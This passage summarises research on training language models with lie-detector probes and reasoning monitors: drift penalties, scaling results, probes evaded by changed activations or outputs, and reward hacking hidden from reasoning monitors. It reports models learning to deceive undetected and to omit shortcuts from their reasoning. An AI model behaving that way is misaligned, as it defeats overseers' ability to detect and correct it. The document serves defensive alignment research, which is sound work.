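GRPO also penalises the model for drifting from a reference model, which here was a copy already trained on the preferred answers that didn't lie much. The penalty is a coefficient β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for different answers have moved from the reference model's. Developers usually include it to stop the model from producing nonsense that happens to score well.

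If training continued until the model could not improve any further, the probability of each answer would be proportional to

(probability under the reference model) × e^(reward/β)

An undetected lie earns 1 point more than the truth, so training multiplies its odds against the truth by e^(1/β). Suppose the reference model tells one undetected lie for every 100 honest answers, and ignore the lies that the probe flags:

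| β | Odds of an undetected lie multiplied by | Share of answers that are undetected lies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 99.5% |

The experiments found an effect in the same direction. When the detector's hit rate was about 70%, about 90% of answers were undetected lies at β below 0.05, and lying fell towards zero as β increased. When the hit rate was about 90%, changing β made much less difference. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the reward model then had too few missed lies to learn from, so the penalty had little to prevent.

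Their default β was 0.1. At that value, the formula predicts almost constant lying if the reward model identifies exactly which lies the probe misses. So the penalty can't be the main reason only 8% of answers were lies with the 95% probe.

The formula also suggests why lying rose suddenly under GRPO. When β is 0.1, a lie's odds relative to the truth fall about sevenfold if it scores 0.2 points below the truth and rise about sevenfold if it scores 0.2 points above. A reward model that is slightly better at recognising lies the detector missed can therefore move the AI from mostly honest to mostly deceptive.

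A strong penalty also limits what the model can learn from the rest of its training. Cundy and Gleave aren't sure it would be practical for the most advanced models, since developers of reasoning models have been using ever smaller values of β. They advise anyone who trains with a lie detector to make sure it catches more than 90% of lies on relevant data, to prefer off-policy methods, and to keep a strong penalty for drifting from an honest reference model. They also recommend holding back a separate monitor to check whether the model has adapted to the first one.

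The 90% figure is a rule of thumb from one dataset and models of up to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Different rewards would change the stake ratio, and a better reward model or a weaker drift penalty could raise the safe hit rate.

### Larger models

The method could have worked better or worse on larger models. Probes become more accurate as models grow, but so do reward models, which might then learn to recognise the lies that probes still missed from fewer examples. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, adjusting β during training so that every model drifted by about the same amount.

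With a probe that caught 99% of the lies in the dataset, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the smallest model to 14% for the largest. Qwen models showed a similar but noisier trend. When the probe caught 80% of lies or fewer, larger reward models favoured undetected lies more strongly than smaller ones did, as Cundy and Gleave had feared. But the larger reference models were more honest, which offset this. In most comparisons, the reference model's honesty and the reward model's preference for undetected lies had effects of about the same size.

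Even for the largest model, 14% of answers were undetected lies. If it had told ordinary lies, 99% of which the detector catches, that figure could not have exceeded about 1%, even if every answer had been a lie. Part of the discrepancy comes from how the researchers counted. They used one strict cut-off to classify the lies from all the models, so the more sensitive probe used in training might have flagged some of the 14%. Their judge also agreed with people only 86% of the time.

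Probes fitted on a different dataset left about as many undetected lies but flagged many more honest answers. To catch 90% of lies in the Qwen models, such a probe had to flag more than 30% of honest answers. When expensive labellers review every flag, these false alarms mostly cost money. In the cheaper version, where every flagged answer gets −1, they make honesty less rewarding.

For one Llama model, the false alarm rate reached roughly 50% at a hit rate of 99%. At those rates, honest answers average 0 points in the cheaper version and ordinary lies average −0.97, so honesty is still better. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the cheaper version didn't make the results worse in this situation.

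### When honesty emerges in a coding task

In these experiments the simulated labellers always preferred an undetected lie to the truth. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) studied a setting in which deception doesn't always gain the model anything. The model writes short programs and earns a reward if they pass a test it can see. It can write a program that solves the problem or one that simply returns the answer the test expects. Tests hidden from the model are used to tell which it has done.

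The model gains from the shortcut only when it would otherwise fail. If it can write a program that solves the problem, that program also passes the visible test, so g is zero and even a weak detector should be enough.

The researchers also used the probe more directly than Cundy and Gleave had, subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the probe detected deception, without a learned reward model in between. A model could remain honest, take the shortcut openly, or deceive in one of two ways that the probe misses. Its activations could change so that the probe no longer detected the deception, or its written answers could change to ones that the probe doesn't flag.

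*The Obfuscation Atlas* reports that the activations changed during training whether or not there was a penalty for being flagged. The penalty encouraged only the change in written answers. The paper shows mathematically that policy-gradient methods such as GRPO should produce this result, because they make whole answers more or less likely according to their reward and don't directly adjust the activations to lower the probe's score.

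The models became honest when the penalties for being flagged and for drifting were both large enough. Taufeeque and colleagues reliably got honest models with the drift coefficient at 0.1. Those models performed about as well as models that had never had an incentive to take the shortcut, so the penalties did little to reduce performance in this task.

This fits the condition on the best remaining option. Raising the penalty for a flag increases L, which lowers the hit rate needed for each kind of deception. It has no effect on deception that the probe never catches, so the drift penalty is needed there. The effect of the 0.1 coefficient depends on the size of the rewards, so it isn't a general recommendation. Cundy and Gleave used the same value by default and, when the probe was weak, got a model that lied in 93% of its answers.

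### Training pressure on written reasoning

Training that puts direct pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning can make that reasoning less useful to a monitor. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run of this kind, which didn't contribute to any released model.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results. Terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process couldn't see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

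A monitor that caught every shortcut mentioned in the reasoning, and no others, would have had a hit rate of 88.8% at the start and 63.6% at the end. With no false alarms, it could have deterred acts with a stake ratio of up to 0.89 at the start, but only up to 0.64 by the end.

The monitor's own records would have shown the opposite. Suppose shortcuts rose by 26%, as the features associated with them did. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, there would be 126 at the end. The model would mention 80 of them, down from 89, and leave 46 unmentioned, up from 11. An overseer who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would think the model was improving.

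If training penalises signs of reward hacking in the reasoning, a model can avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts and the reward they earned, or by leaving them out of its reasoning, possibly without losing any reward. Cundy and Gleave cite a similar 2025 result by Baker and colleagues, who penalised a model for writing down plans to hack its reward and found that its reasoning changed to avoid the monitor. The strength of the effect may differ between models. Cheng notes that Gemini models generally have more control over what they write in their reasoning than OpenAI's models do.

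A developer that does not apply this pressure to the written reasoning can still use that reasoning for the kind of separate monitor that Cundy and Gleave recommend.

### Checking a trained model with a second detector

Sometimes the original probe can still be useful after training. The GRPO model that lied in 93% of its answers had learned to stay below the probe's cut-off, but many of its lies still scored much higher than honest answers. A lower cut-off could have caught those lies, but it would also have raised more false alarms. A developer would need to know to check the scores below the original cut-off, since the probe would flag almost nothing above it.

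How much a second detector adds depends on whether it misses the same lies as the first. Suppose each catches 90% of the lies in a dataset, and training leaves only the lies that the first one misses. If their mistakes are independent, the second still catches 90% of the remaining lies. But if it misses 80% of the lies that the first one misses, it catches only 20% of them. Two probes fitted on the same examples could easily share this many misses, so the developer has to measure what share of the trained model's lies the second detector catches.

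The second detector also becomes less informative if developers use it to decide which models to keep. Suppose every training run produces a deceptive model, and the detector has an independent 90% chance of exposing each one. If the developers discard each model it exposes and train another, there is a 65% chance that one of the first ten will pass. Repeated selection therefore has a similar effect to training a model against the detector directly.
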